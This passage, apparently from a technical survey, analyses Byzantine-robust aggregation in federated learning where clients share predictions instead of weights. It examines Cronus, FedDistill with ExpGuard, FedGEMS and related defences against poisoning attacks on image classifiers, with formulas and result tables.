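| Coordinate-wise median | $1/2$ | $\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt d$ |
| Krum | $(n-2)/2n$ | $\sigma n\sqrt d$ |
| Bulyan | $(n-3)/4n$ | $\sigma\sqrt d$ |
| Cronus | $1/2$ | $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ |

Most of the improvement comes from the shorter vectors, not from the new rule. For the Purchase network, $\sqrt d$ is about 847 for weights and 10 for predictions, so the median's rate falls by a factor of 85 as soon as clients send predictions. With 10% attackers, replacing the median with the Cronus rule lowers it by another factor of three. With ten classes and 10% attackers, the two rules have the same rate. (These factors compare only the growth with $d$, because $\sigma$ measures different things for weights and for predictions.)

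The error limit is also independent of dimension only for a single public example. The server handles 10,000 examples separately, and attackers can push the error on each one up to the limit. Because squared errors add up, the error over the whole message can be 100 times the error for one example. This is probably less harmful than the same effect among weights, where small changes to every weight can add up to a large change in the output. Training on slightly wrong labels produces a slightly wrong function.

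### The filter

Cronus takes its robust rule from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017). Errors in random directions largely cancel, so attackers can move an average far only by pushing the same way, and the rule exploits the extra variance this creates in that direction. In the example with 10,000 entries, the attackers add about 900 to the variance along their chosen direction, where the honest variance is 1.

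For each public example, the server computes the mean $\bar Y$ of the clients' vectors and their covariance matrix. The matrix's leading eigenvector $v^*$ is the direction of greatest variance, and its eigenvalue $\lambda^*$ is the variance in that direction. If $\lambda^*\le 9$, the server accepts the mean. Otherwise it draws a random number $Z$ between 0 and 1, with probability density $2x$, and removes every vector $Y_i$ for which

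$$|v^*\cdot(Y_i-\bar Y)|\;\ge\; Z\,\max_j|v^*\cdot(Y_j-\bar Y)|.$$

The server then repeats the process with the remaining vectors. It always removes the farthest vector, but because the density makes large values of $Z$ more likely, it removes a vector half as far out with a probability of only one quarter. The filter also removes some honest vectors, but the proof shows that, on average, it removes more false vectors than honest ones as long as the variance is too large.

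### The threshold of 9

The filter cannot work as printed in *Cronus*, because the variance of probability vectors never reaches its threshold of 9. Along any unit direction, two probability vectors are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so their variance is at most $(\sqrt2)^2/4=0.5$. This maximum occurs when half the clients are certain of one class and the other half are certain of another. Even then, the server would accept the mean at the first check, with the attackers' predictions included.

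The number 9 comes from a proof that assumes an honest variance of at most 1 in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues satisfy this assumption by dividing all the vectors by $\sigma$, which is equivalent to comparing $\lambda^*$ with $9\sigma^2$. But the server does not know $\sigma$, which varies between examples because honest models agree about a clear photograph of a ship and disagree about a blurred one. Even with the right $\sigma$, the filter could act only on examples where $\sigma^2$ is below about 0.056. Diakonikolas and colleagues also had trouble with thresholds in practice, as a direct implementation of an earlier filter often removed no outliers. They therefore tuned theirs to discard roughly a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points.

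The experiments in *Cronus* used a simpler version with no threshold. The server removes the fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of vectors farthest out along $v^*$, recomputes the direction, and repeats the removal once. Any protection from filtering in the experiments came from this version.

Removing a fixed fraction of the vectors can fail when attackers make up nearly half of the clients. Suppose 16 honest clients and 15 attackers classify an example with two possible classes. Eight honest clients give the correct class a probability of 1, the other eight give it 0.6, and the attackers all give it 0. The mean is 0.41. The confident honest clients are farthest from it, at a distance of 0.59, compared with 0.41 for the attackers. If the server removes eight vectors per pass (7.5, rounded up), it removes the confident honest clients first. The mean then drops to 0.21, and the second pass removes the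 other honest clients. Only the attackers are left, so the combined prediction is 0, which is worse than the plain mean.

Measuring distance from the median would prevent this. The median of the 31 values is 0.6, so the attackers would be farthest from it and the server would remove them. Diakonikolas and colleagues recommend this change because attackers can shift the mean. With only five attackers, the mean would be 0.61 and the original filter would remove all five.

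### What the theorem covers

The theorem behind the filter guarantees an error of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, with probability 9/10, if the number of clients is at least of order $(d/\varepsilon)\log d$. The CIFAR-10 experiment had ten classes and 31 clients, 15 of them Byzantine. Ignoring an unstated constant factor, the formula gives about 48 clients for that experiment and about 950 for Purchase, which has 100 classes and the same number of clients.

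The constants in the proof are much larger. One step requires at least $360\,d/\varepsilon$ vectors, or about 7,400 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Another requires $\varepsilon\le1/144$, which rules out even one attacker among 31 clients. Together the two conditions require more than half a million clients for a task with ten classes. Such constants are usually larger than necessary, and the filter may well work with far fewer clients, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the federations in the experiments. Diakonikolas and colleagues used 1,000 vectors per dimension in their test of mean estimation, whereas the CIFAR-10 federation had about three per dimension.

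Nor does that proof support the breakdown point of one half that *Cronus* lists. Later work does, for modified filters. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, proved that one version works for any $\varepsilon<1/2$, and *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (2020) contains a similar result. The guarantee gets very weak near one half. Zhu and colleagues show that the variance of the points their filter keeps is within a factor of

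$$\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

of the smallest possible. This factor is 2.8 for 10% attackers and 992 for 15 attackers among 31 clients. Since the variance of probability vectors cannot exceed 0.5 anyway, a factor of 992 is informative only if the honest clients agree almost perfectly.

Better algorithms can improve on this factor but cannot avoid the problem. According to *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), the best possible error is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon}$. Ignoring the constant, this is $0.35\sigma$ when 10% of clients are attackers and $3.9\sigma$ when 15 of 31 are. The rate $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the table omits the factor $1/\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon}$, which matters little when attackers are few but a lot when they are almost half of the clients.

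One argument for sending predictions has weakened since 2019. Chang and colleagues considered the filter impractical for parameter vectors because the computation it needs grows with $d^3$. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RandEigen, which needs computation nearly proportional to the size of the input. RandEigen projects the vectors at random into a space with far fewer dimensions, finds the direction of greatest variance there, and stops when that variance no longer changes between passes, so it needs no threshold based on clean data. The theory covers attackers making up less than one twelfth of the clients, although the method also worked with 20% in experiments. A server can now filter whole updates, but only if all its clients train the same architecture.

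### Results against attackers

Chang and colleagues tested Cronus on four datasets, with one architecture per dataset. For CIFAR-10 they used 16 honest clients with 2,500 private images each and added as many attackers as each rule's stated breakdown point allowed.

The experiments used four attacks: label flipping, "A Little Is Enough", one in which the attackers send a vector arbitrarily far from the honest mean, and the two-client collusion attack that Krum's scoring guards against. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under whichever attack did the most damage.

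| Method | Attackers added to 16 honest clients | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 1 | 88.4 | 11.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 15 | 89.1 | 15.1 |
| Krum | 13 | 84.5 | 18.0 |
| Bulyan | 4 | 89.0 | 75.6 |
| Cronus | 15 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Cronus lost 2.1 percentage points with 15 attackers, while Krum lost 66.5 with 13. On the other datasets, too, Cronus lost little: accuracy fell from 89.6% to 88.0% on Purchase and from 91.1% to 89.8% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. (One passage of the paper gives losses of 4.8 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for Purchase, but the tables show 2.1 and 1.6.)

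Clients also benefited from joining Cronus when it was under attack. Those that trained alone reached 66.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on Purchase, about 11 or 12 points below Cronus under its worst attack.

It is less clear how much the filter contributed beyond the effect of sending predictions, because none of the tests combined predictions with a plain average. Three of the four attacks also originated in parameter space, where an attacker can send numbers of any size. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) later introduced attacks designed for predictions, which weaken the filter.

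Cronus is less accurate than federated averaging when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, it reached 80.1%, compared with 88.4% for federated averaging and 90.2% for one model trained on all the clients' data. The gap to federated averaging was 4.8 points on SVHN, 3.7 on Purchase and 1.5 on handwritten digits. A likely reason is that combined predictions on 10,000 public examples convey only part of what the clients' weights contain. Bulyan may be a risky alternative, even for a federation with one architecture and few attackers. It matched federated averaging on CIFAR-10 without an attack and still reached 75.6% with four attackers, but on SVHN, nine attackers among 41 clients reduced its accuracy from 94.5% to 15.5%.

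### Clients with different architectures

In separate tests on Purchase, Chang and colleagues combined fully connected networks of different sizes. The smallest had no hidden layer and the largest had three, with 1,024, 512 and 256 units. All clients in these tests were honest.

Mixing architectures did little harm by itself. Federations of 16 clients that all used the same network reached between 88.4% and 89.6%, depending on the network, and a federation with four clients for each of those four network types averaged 89.3%.

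Another test compared a single federation of 16 clients with the same clients split into four federations of four identical clients each. A server faces roughly this choice if its only alternative is to run a separate rule for each architecture.

| Hidden layers | Accuracy among four identical clients | Accuracy in the mixed federation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.1 | 78.1 |
| 1,024 | 85.5 | 88.7 |
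| 512 and 256 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| 1,024 and 256 | 86.7 | 88.1 |

All four types gained, and the weakest gained most. Chang and colleagues attribute the improvement to heterogeneity, but the mixed federation also had four times as many clients and so four times as much private data. This probably explains much of the gain, particularly for the stronger networks. Weak models do not seem to reduce the accuracy of strong ones much. When four clients without hidden layers joined twelve stronger ones, the accuracy of the stronger types changed by −0.6 to +0.2 points.

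These tests support the claim that clients with different networks can learn from each other through predictions, at least when the networks belong to one family. *Cronus* tested mixed architectures and attacks only separately, so it does not show that the method can handle both at once. Other researchers later included the method in poisoning tests with mixed models.

The combination could be harder than either part, because the filter compares clients' predictions and a small honest network predicts differently from a large one. In the mixed federation, the four clients without hidden layers were about ten points less accurate than the rest. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will stand out along the direction of greatest variance, much as colluding attackers do. A server configured for four attackers among 16 clients removes two vectors per pass, four in total, and on some examples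 those could be the predictions of the four weakest honest clients. The strong clients would lose little, but attackers would stay in the average if their predictions were closer to the majority than the weak clients' predictions were.

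## FedDistill: attacks and defences in prediction space

Roux and colleagues used a system called FedDistill to compare the Cronus filter with a plain average of clients' predictions, a comparison missing from *Cronus*. They also designed attacks specifically for predictions. Their experiments included attackers, but all clients in a federation trained the same architecture.

Unlike Cronus, FedDistill has a global model. In each round, the server sends the model's parameters to the clients. Each client trains the model further on its private data, then returns class probabilities for every example in an unlabelled public dataset. The server averages these probabilities and uses them as labels to train the next global model on the public examples. It trains this model from scratch every round, because continuing from the previous one gave poor accuracy even after longer training.

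Simple attacks did little harm to FedDistill. On CINIC-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, federated averaging collapsed when a tenth of the clients sent random noise as their parameters. With FedDistill, accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when nine of the 20 clients were attackers that agreed on a random label for each public example.

### Why predictions limit the damage

Roux and colleagues give two reasons. First, Byzantine clients affect the server's parameters only indirectly, through the labels on which the server trains. Second, those labels are bounded. Each label is a vector of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so it lies in the probability simplex, which for three classes is a triangle with corners (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Two points in the simplex are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, which is the distance between two corners.

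Together these facts limit how far attackers can push the server's training. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on one public example is

$$\nabla_w\mathcal L=J^{\top}(h-y),$$

where $h$ is the server network's prediction, $y$ is the label, and $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's logits (its raw class scores) with respect to its parameters $w$. The label enters only through subtraction. Let $\alpha$ be the Byzantine share of the clients, $Y_H$ the average honest prediction and $Y_B$ the average Byzantine one. The server ought to train on $Y_H$ but actually trains on $\bar Y=(1-\alpha)Y_H+\alpha Y_B$. In the difference between the two gradients, $h$ cancels:

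$$J^{\top}(h-\bar Y)-J^{\top}(h-Y_H)=\alpha J^{\top}(Y_H-Y_B).$$

If $C$ is the most that $J^{\top}$ can stretch a vector, the length of this error is at most

$$C\alpha\,\lVert Y_H-Y_B\rVert\le\sqrt2\,C\alpha.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the network and the public data but not on what the attackers send. So if the server trains until the gradient on the corrupted labels is zero, the gradient on the honest labels has norm at most $\sqrt2\,C\alpha$ at that point, whereas parameter averaging has no such limit.

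The bound is less informative when attackers are numerous. It rises smoothly from $0.69C$ at 49% attackers to $0.72C$ at 51%, with nothing to mark the point at which they become a majority. A small gradient does not guarantee an accurate model either, and what matters for accuracy is largely which class has the highest probability in the label. Suppose the honest average gives the correct class a probability $p$ and some wrong class $q$. If all attackers put their full probability on the wrong class, it wins when $\alpha+(1-\alpha)q>(1-\alpha)p$, or

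$$p-q<\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With 10% attackers, the wrong class wins only if the honest clients' lead is below 0.11. With nine attackers among 20 clients, the threshold rises to 0.82, so the attackers can change all labels except those on which honest clients are very confident. If more than half the clients are attackers, they can change every label.

The bound also covers only one round of server training. Every client starts the next round from the resulting model, but the analysis does not cover how the error carries over into later rounds.

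### When the median is not a probability vector

In prediction space, some familiar rules have the new problem that their output may not be a probability vector, even though all the clients' vectors have the same length and their entries have the same meaning. Suppose three clients send (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0), which is not a probability vector and gives the server no label. Roux and colleagues give a milder example, with predictions of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1). Their median is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which adds up to 0.9. The trimmed mean can have the same problem, but the plain mean, the geometric median and Krum always return a probability vector.

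Roux and colleagues therefore exclude coordinate-wise rules, but the result can be repaired by dividing it by its sum, as Reguieg, El Kamili and Sabir (2026) do in *FedEMA-Distill*. This turns (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) into about (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). The division fails for (0, 0, 0), but networks normally produce probabilities slightly above zero. If the three clients in the first example each gave their top class 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the median would be (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and the repaired label would give each class one third, which is reasonable when the clients all disagree.

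Staying in the simplex is not enough to preserve the predicted class. Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, point out that an estimate can be very close to the honest average and still favour a different class. For example, (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) are only 0.014 apart. Dhasade and colleagues study servers that combine predictions to answer a query, without training a model on them. They need only the top class, so they can use the trimmed mean without repairing its sum. They prove that it picks the same class as the average of all $n$ uncorrupted predictions if that average's lead over its second choice is at least

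$$2\sigma_x\Bigl(\frac{\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f}+\frac{\sqrt f}{\sqrt{n-f}}\Bigr).$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the clients' uncorrupted probabilities for the class on which they differ most. With four attackers among 17 clients, the lead must be at least 5.6 standard deviations. With nine among 20, it must be at least about 35, and since a lead cannot exceed 1, the guarantee then applies only where $\sigma_x$ is below 0.03. Robust rules may well do better in practice, but when nearly half the clients are attackers, the guarantee covers only examples on which the clients' uncorrupted predictions almost completely agree.

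### Two attacks designed for predictions

Random labels are a weak attack because they have no pattern, so a network trained on many examples can partly ignore them. Roux and colleagues designed two stronger attacks. Both assume that Byzantine clients can see every honest prediction before they send their own.

In the loss-maximising attack, attackers choose the predictions that make the combined label worst under the server's own loss function. For the usual losses, this means putting all probability on the class that the honest clients consider least likely. In the class-similarity attack, they instead pick the class least similar to the honest clients' top choice, measuring similarity by how the probabilities of two classes vary together in a pretrained model's predictions. Roux and colleagues acknowledge that attackers would not normally have such a model and treat the result as an upper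 limit, although attackers might be able to use the server's model from an earlier round instead.

The following example has eleven honest clients and nine attackers, and assumes that "dog" is the class least similar to "ship".

| Class | Honest average | Label under the loss-maximising attack | Label under the class-similarity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.70 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Truck | 0.20 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
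| Dog | 0.08 | 0.044 | **0.494** |
| Cat | 0.02 | **0.461** | 0.011 |

On CINIC-10, the loss-maximising attack reduced the accuracy of the plain average to 54.6% and the class-similarity attack reduced it to 45.9%. The class-similarity attack probably does more harm because it assigns every picture of a ship to the same wrong class, so the server's network can learn the false rule that ships are dogs. The loss-maximising attack uses the least likely class for each picture, which can change from one ship to the next.

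These results qualify the claim that predictions are safe in themselves, since a large minority can still do serious damage.

### ExpGuard

Cronus and the geometric median treat every public example separately. They may therefore miss a client whose predictions are only slightly suspicious on each of 90,000 examples, even though the pattern across all of them is obvious. Roux and colleagues' defence, ExpGuard, adds up the evidence across examples and rounds.

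The server gives each client $i$ an outlier score $\sigma_i$ based on its predictions for the whole public dataset. It then updates the client's weight $p_i$ and uses the weights to average the predictions $Y_i$ for each example $x$:

$$p_i^{t+1}=p_i^t\,e^{-\sigma_i},\qquad \bar Y^{t+1}(x)=\frac{\sum_i p_i^{t+1}\,Y_i^{t+1}(x)}{\sum_i p_i^{t+1}}.$$

In the version that worked best, the score measures how far a client's predictions lie from the rest along the direction of greatest variance, which Cronus also uses. ExpGuard keeps every client but quickly reduces the weight of those with high scores. If attackers score 0.5 higher than honest clients in every round, their relative weight falls to 14% after four rounds and 0.7% after ten.

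The formula has no parameter to control how strongly the weights respond to differences in score, so an implementation has to scale the scores sensibly. If the server simply summed distances over 90,000 examples, an average difference of 0.001 per example would add up to 90, and the client with the lowest score would get practically all the weight.

The table gives the server model's accuracy with nine Byzantine clients among 20. Clothing1M is a large set of clothing photographs with unreliable labels.

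| Dataset and attack | No attack | Mean | Cronus | Geometric median | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, random labels | 80.2 | 76.9 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| CINIC-10, loss-maximising | 80.2 | 54.6 | 71.1 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| CINIC-10, class-similarity | 80.2 | 45.9 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10, class-similarity | 87.7 | 68.4 | 74.5 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-100, loss-maximising | 66.8 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
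| Clothing1M, loss-maximising | 69.0 | 40.3 | 61.4 | 58.3 | 68.3 |

The Cronus filter helps against the new attacks, scoring 20 points higher than the plain average in the third row. It doesn't help against random labels, and the geometric median, an older and simpler rule, beats it in every row except the last. ExpGuard performs best against both new attacks and loses only one point under the class-similarity attack on CINIC-10.

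The way ExpGuard computes its scores seems to matter more than its memory. When Roux and colleagues based the scores on distance from the geometric median, accuracy in the third row was 71.9%, hardly better than the geometric median alone. When they used the Cronus estimate instead, it was 66.1%. On CIFAR-10, the same two combinations fell to 10.7% and 2.3% under the class-similarity attack. Random guessing would give 10%, so at 2.3% the server must have systematically learned wrong answers. The attackers probably looked more normal than the honest clients and so received most of the weight. Because weights carry over, an early mistake of this kind gets worse with every round.

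Memory also helps little against a client that behaves honestly until the last round. Such a client enters that round with a normal weight, and only one round's score counts against it. Since FedDistill trains its server model from scratch each round, the last round's labels largely determine the final model.

### Attackers that copy honest mistakes

Both attacks are easy to spot because the attackers give full probability to a class that honest clients rate as very unlikely. Roux and colleagues therefore also tested a concealed form of each attack, which they call Hiding in Plain Sight. On each example, the attackers can send only a mixture of the honest clients' predictions. The most harmful mixture is always a single honest prediction, so the attackers copy whichever honest client is most wrong on that example.

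Suppose ten honest clients give a picture of a ship probabilities of 0.75 for "ship" and 0.20 for "truck", while an eleventh honest client mistakes it for a truck and gives 0.10 and just under 0.90. If nine attackers copy the eleventh client, the average is about 0.43 for "ship" and 0.55 for "truck", so the label becomes "truck".

Robust rules can make this worse. The nine attackers and the client they copy make up ten of the 20 vectors, and a point that holds half the total weight always minimises the sum of distances. Unless the other ten clients' predictions all differ from the copied prediction in exactly the same direction, the geometric median is exactly the copied prediction. Krum would also choose it, since each of the ten identical vectors has a score of zero.

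On CIFAR-100, ExpGuard's accuracy was 66.8% without an attack, 62.1% under the open class-similarity attack and 46.4% under the concealed version. On CINIC-10, the concealed attack reduced its accuracy to 72.9%. Roux and colleagues found that the plain mean resisted concealed attacks slightly better than ExpGuard did. They still prefer ExpGuard because the server does not know which attack to expect and the mean does far worse against open attacks.

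Concealment also limits what attackers can do, because they have no mistake to copy when all honest clients agree about an example. This probably explains why ExpGuard still reached 83.2% on CIFAR-10, where honest clients have less room to disagree among ten classes than among the hundred in CIFAR-100. As with parameter-space rules, the damage depends on how much honest clients differ.

A server could look for clients that send identical predictions, much as the rule in *PRODIGY* penalises updates that are suspiciously alike. But attackers could avoid sending exact copies by choosing slightly different mixtures near the most harmful prediction.

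### Public data and uneven private data

Roux and colleagues gave all clients data from the same distribution and considered only classification, where every prediction lies in the simplex. The outputs of a model that predicts a price or a temperature have no such limit, so the bound of $\sqrt2$ would disappear unless the server imposed its own range.

The public data must also resemble the private data. For CIFAR-100, Roux and colleagues tried two other image collections as the public dataset, but neither gave good accuracy, so they used the same training images as both public and private data. That is acceptable for comparing attacks, but a real federation could not do it without giving up privacy, so the 46.4% figure comes from an artificial setting.

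Dhasade and colleagues later reran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with uneven private data. Four of the 17 clients were corrupted, and all 17 used the same small residual network. Under the class-similarity attack, the plain mean reached 55.6% accuracy, while the geometric median and the trimmed mean both reached 59.7%. A new attack did more damage by promoting the honest clients' second-choice class, which is the closest to overtaking their first choice. It reduced the mean to 42.7% and the geometric median to 45.3%.

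Their own defence replaces the fixed rule with a small neural network, which the server trains on labelled examples against simulated attackers. Against the strongest attack, where attackers use the server's rule to optimise their predictions, this defence reached 48.2%, compared with 27.8% for the best fixed rule. Unlike FedDistill, it requires labelled data on the server. Dhasade and colleagues considered ExpGuard unsuitable for their setting because it relies on tracking the same clients over time.

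Reguieg and colleagues also used uneven data. In *FedEMA-Distill*, the server smooths its model's parameters over successive rounds so that one bad set of labels has less effect. With 25% attackers on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50.0% with the plain mean, 78.0% with the repaired median and 77.5% with a trimmed mean, compared with 80.4% without an attack. The attacks seem to have been fairly easy to resist, since the attackers sent flipped labels or random predictions and the trimmed mean worked despite trimming only 10%, less than the attackers' share.

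The published procedure also has a problem, because it divides the public examples evenly among the clients in a round. On CIFAR-10, 20 clients would each label 500 of the 10,000 examples, so each example would get only one prediction. The median of one prediction is that prediction, so no aggregation rule could protect the label. The reported gap between the mean and the median is possible only if several clients labelled each example in the attack experiments.

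Uneven data can also make some honest clients' predictions nearly worthless. *Who to Trust?* (2025) considers clients whose private data cover only some of the classes. A client whose data include no ships will misclassify every ship, and a concealed attacker could copy those mistakes.

### If clients did not share an architecture

FedDistill's clients could send predictions to the server without changes to the method even if their networks differed, because the predictions would have the same format. However, the server sends back parameters, which only clients with the server's architecture can load. Reguieg and colleagues suggest that other clients ignore the parameters and continue from their own last model. Those clients would still contribute predictions, but they would learn nothing from the federation. Reguieg and colleagues name only one network for their CIFAR experiments, so those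 results do not test the suggestion.

The server could instead return the combined predictions, as in Cronus, and let each client train on them. The gradient bound would then apply to each client, with its own constant $C$, because the derivation does not depend on the architecture. Honest clients would also no longer start each round from a model that attackers may have corrupted.

The defences would probably suffer more. In a federation with one architecture and IID data, honest clients differ mainly by chance, so none of them should stand out over many rounds. But a small network among large ones makes the same kinds of mistakes in every round. If its outlier score is consistently 0.3 higher than the others', ExpGuard will reduce its weight to 5% of theirs after ten rounds, even without attackers. A weaker architecture also gives concealed attackers more mistakes to copy.

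*LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) returns to Krum but uses it to compare clients' logits. Each client starts with random inputs and adjusts them until its own model gives a high logit for a chosen class. It does this for every class and reports the average logits as a "fingerprint", a table of 100 numbers for a ten-class task. The server runs Krum, MultiKrum or Bulyan on the fingerprints to choose clients, then combines the chosen clients' parameters as usual. The method needs no public dataset.

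With two attackers among ten or twelve clients, the fingerprint versions kept the success rate of hidden triggers and label attacks below 20% in all eleven settings where the attacks worked against plain averaging. They did about as well as the original rules, which compare up to 49,090 times as many numbers. However, Tijani and colleagues tested only IID data and one architecture at a time, and left forged fingerprints to future work. This gap is serious because each client computes its own fingerprint and could report a clean model's fingerprint while sending a poisoned model.

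Fingerprints from different architectures have the same dimensions but may still be far apart, because logits have no fixed scale and one honest architecture may produce much larger values than another. The fingerprints could then form two distant groups, which is the same problem Krum had with padded parameters. Converting the logits to probabilities would remove the difference in scale, but this made attackers harder to detect in Tijani and colleagues' tests.

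Wen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested attackers and different architectures together in *SVAFD*, with 100 clients, three sizes of residual network and moderately uneven data. Each client learns only from the peers whose average logits for each class most resemble its own, rather than from a single average over all clients, so honest clients can benefit even when attackers are a majority. With 40% to 60% malicious clients, this improved accuracy over undefended distillation under all eight attacks, by between 3% and 29% on average. But the threat model assumes that even malicious clients report their class averages honestly. An attacker that copied an honest client's averages could join that client's group and then send false predictions.

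## Poisoning tests in federations whose models differ

The usual undefended baseline for these tests is FedMD, which Daliang Li and Junpu Wang introduced in 2019 for clients that design their own networks. It needs a public dataset with labels. Each client first trains on the public dataset and then on its private data. In every later round, the clients compute logits for the public examples, the server averages them, and each client trains to reproduce the average and then trains on its private data again.

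DS-FL, which Sohei Itahara and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses unlabelled public data. Its server averages the clients' predictions, then sharpens the result by dividing each entry by a small temperature and applying softmax, which exponentiates the entries and divides them by their sum. Suppose the honest clients' average prediction is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the first class is correct, and attackers put all their probability on the third. With a temperature of 0.1, the server produces the following labels.

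| Attackers | Average | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.40, 0.24, 0.36 | 0.53, 0.11, 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.35, 0.21, 0.44 | 0.27, 0.07, 0.66 |

Sharpening helps as long as the correct class still leads. Once a wrong class leads, sharpening makes the label more confidently wrong.

### Checking predictions against labels

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *FEDGEMS*, proposed two systems in which the server trains a network of its own, larger than any client's. In the simpler one, FedGEM, the server averages the clients' logits as in FedMD, trains on the average and the true labels, and sends its own logits back for the clients to learn from. FedGEMS uses the labels to decide whose predictions to trust. For each public example, the server does one of three things:

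- If its network predicts the right class, it trains on the true label and stores its logits.
- If its network is wrong now but was right in an earlier round, it trains on the label and the stored logits.
- If its network has never been right, it asks the clients, discards those that predict the wrong class, and trains on the label and a weighted average of the rest.

The weight of a client $j$ that passes the check depends on the entropy $H_j$ of its prediction, which is low when the client is confident:

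$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{1/H_j}}{\sum_k e^{1/H_k}}.$$

This comes close to picking a single client. With ten classes, a client that gives the right class a probability of 0.99 gets about 128,000 times the weight of one that gives it 0.80, if each splits the remaining probability evenly among the other classes. An attacker that knows the public labels could therefore get nearly all the weight on any example, but only by confidently giving the right answer, which does little harm.

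Attackers also get few chances to influence the server, because the server stops querying clients about examples it has learned. With 25,000 public examples, FedGEMS clients uploaded less than 2% as much data per round as FedMD clients.

### One or two attackers among sixteen clients

Cheng and colleagues tested attackers in a federation whose clients had different architectures. They divided CIFAR-10 into public and private halves, and split the private half unevenly among 16 clients. The clients' networks had 11, 14 or 17 layers but all belonged to one family, residual networks. The server's network had 56 layers.

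They adapted three attacks from earlier work. In the first, a single client adds a large vector to the honest mean. In the second, a single client uses "A Little Is Enough". The third is the two-client collusion attack from the *Cronus* experiments. The table gives the clients' average accuracy.

| System | No attack | Large shift, one attacker | A Little Is Enough, one attacker | Collusion, two attackers |
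|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD | 51.11 | 16.13 | 16.21 | 22.53 |
| DS-FL | 43.83 | 37.94 | 23.42 | 23.32 |
| Cronus | 53.47 | 53.71 | 53.98 | 53.74 |
| FedGEM | 80.14 | 72.78 | 74.32 | 74.47 |
| FedGEMS | 84.18 | 82.58 | 83.27 | 82.76 |

Clients that trained alone reached 28.58%. FedMD's clients would therefore have done better outside the federation under all three attacks, and DS-FL's clients under two of them.

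Cronus lost nothing, which is some evidence that its filter works when honest architectures differ. But this test was much easier than the original *Cronus* experiments. Attackers made up 6% or 12.5% of the clients, compared with 15 of 31 in the original, and the clients trained similar small residual networks, so the filter had few honest outliers to remove by mistake.

The formula printed in *FEDGEMS* for the "A Little Is Enough" attack implies that one attacker among 16 clients would shift its values by less than a tenth of the honest standard deviation, which would move the average by less than a hundredth of that deviation. That could hardly reduce FedMD's accuracy from 51% to 16%, so the experiment presumably used a larger shift.

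FedGEMS has the best accuracy in every column, but much of this comes from the public data's labels. Cheng and colleagues also trained the clients' networks on all the pooled private data, and these networks reached 83.54%. The public half of CIFAR-10 is equally large and fully labelled, so a client could probably have come close to FedGEMS's 84.18% by training on the public data without the federation. FedMD has access to the same labels, but its 51.11% without an attack suggests that this implementation made little use of them.

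The server's network reached 84.03% when trained only on the public data. Under the large-shift attack, FedGEM's server fell to 55.94%, while FedGEMS's server still reached 87.46%. The check therefore kept the attacker out and let the server gain about three points from the honest clients.

In a further test, eight clients shared one architecture and had evenly divided data. With one or two attackers, FedMD's accuracy fell from 67.53% to between 32.74% and 43.97%. This was a smaller relative loss than in the mixed federation, even though attackers made up twice the share of clients. Mixed architectures may have made FedMD more fragile, but the mixed federation's uneven data could equally explain the difference.

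### Why raw logits are easier to poison

Attackers can do only limited damage to FedDistill because clients send probabilities. Logits can be any size, so a client that sends them can dominate an average much as one that sends parameters can.

Suppose nine honest clients send the logits (4, 1, 0) for a public example, and one attacker sends (0, 0, 100). The average is (3.6, 0.9, 10). FedMD's clients would train to reproduce these numbers directly. A server that applied softmax to the average would get a valid probability vector, but it would give the third class a probability of 0.998.

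If the server instead applied softmax to each client's logits before averaging, the label would be about (0.84, 0.04, 0.12), and the correct class would still have by far the highest probability. With this order, one client among $n$ can change each entry by at most $1/n$.

Softmax also cancels any constant that a client adds to all its logits. An attacker that adds 100 to every entry can mislead clients that try to match the average logits, but has no effect on clients that train on probabilities.

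### Attacks designed for predictions

Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, studied attackers that rearrange their logits so that an unlikely class scores highest, then enlarge them. The rearrangement also destroys information about which classes resemble each other, which is part of what makes distillation useful. They used handwritten digits to test FedMD, DS-FL and FedDF, a system whose server distils the clients' models into a global one. All clients used the same small convolutional network, so the test did not cover differing architectures.

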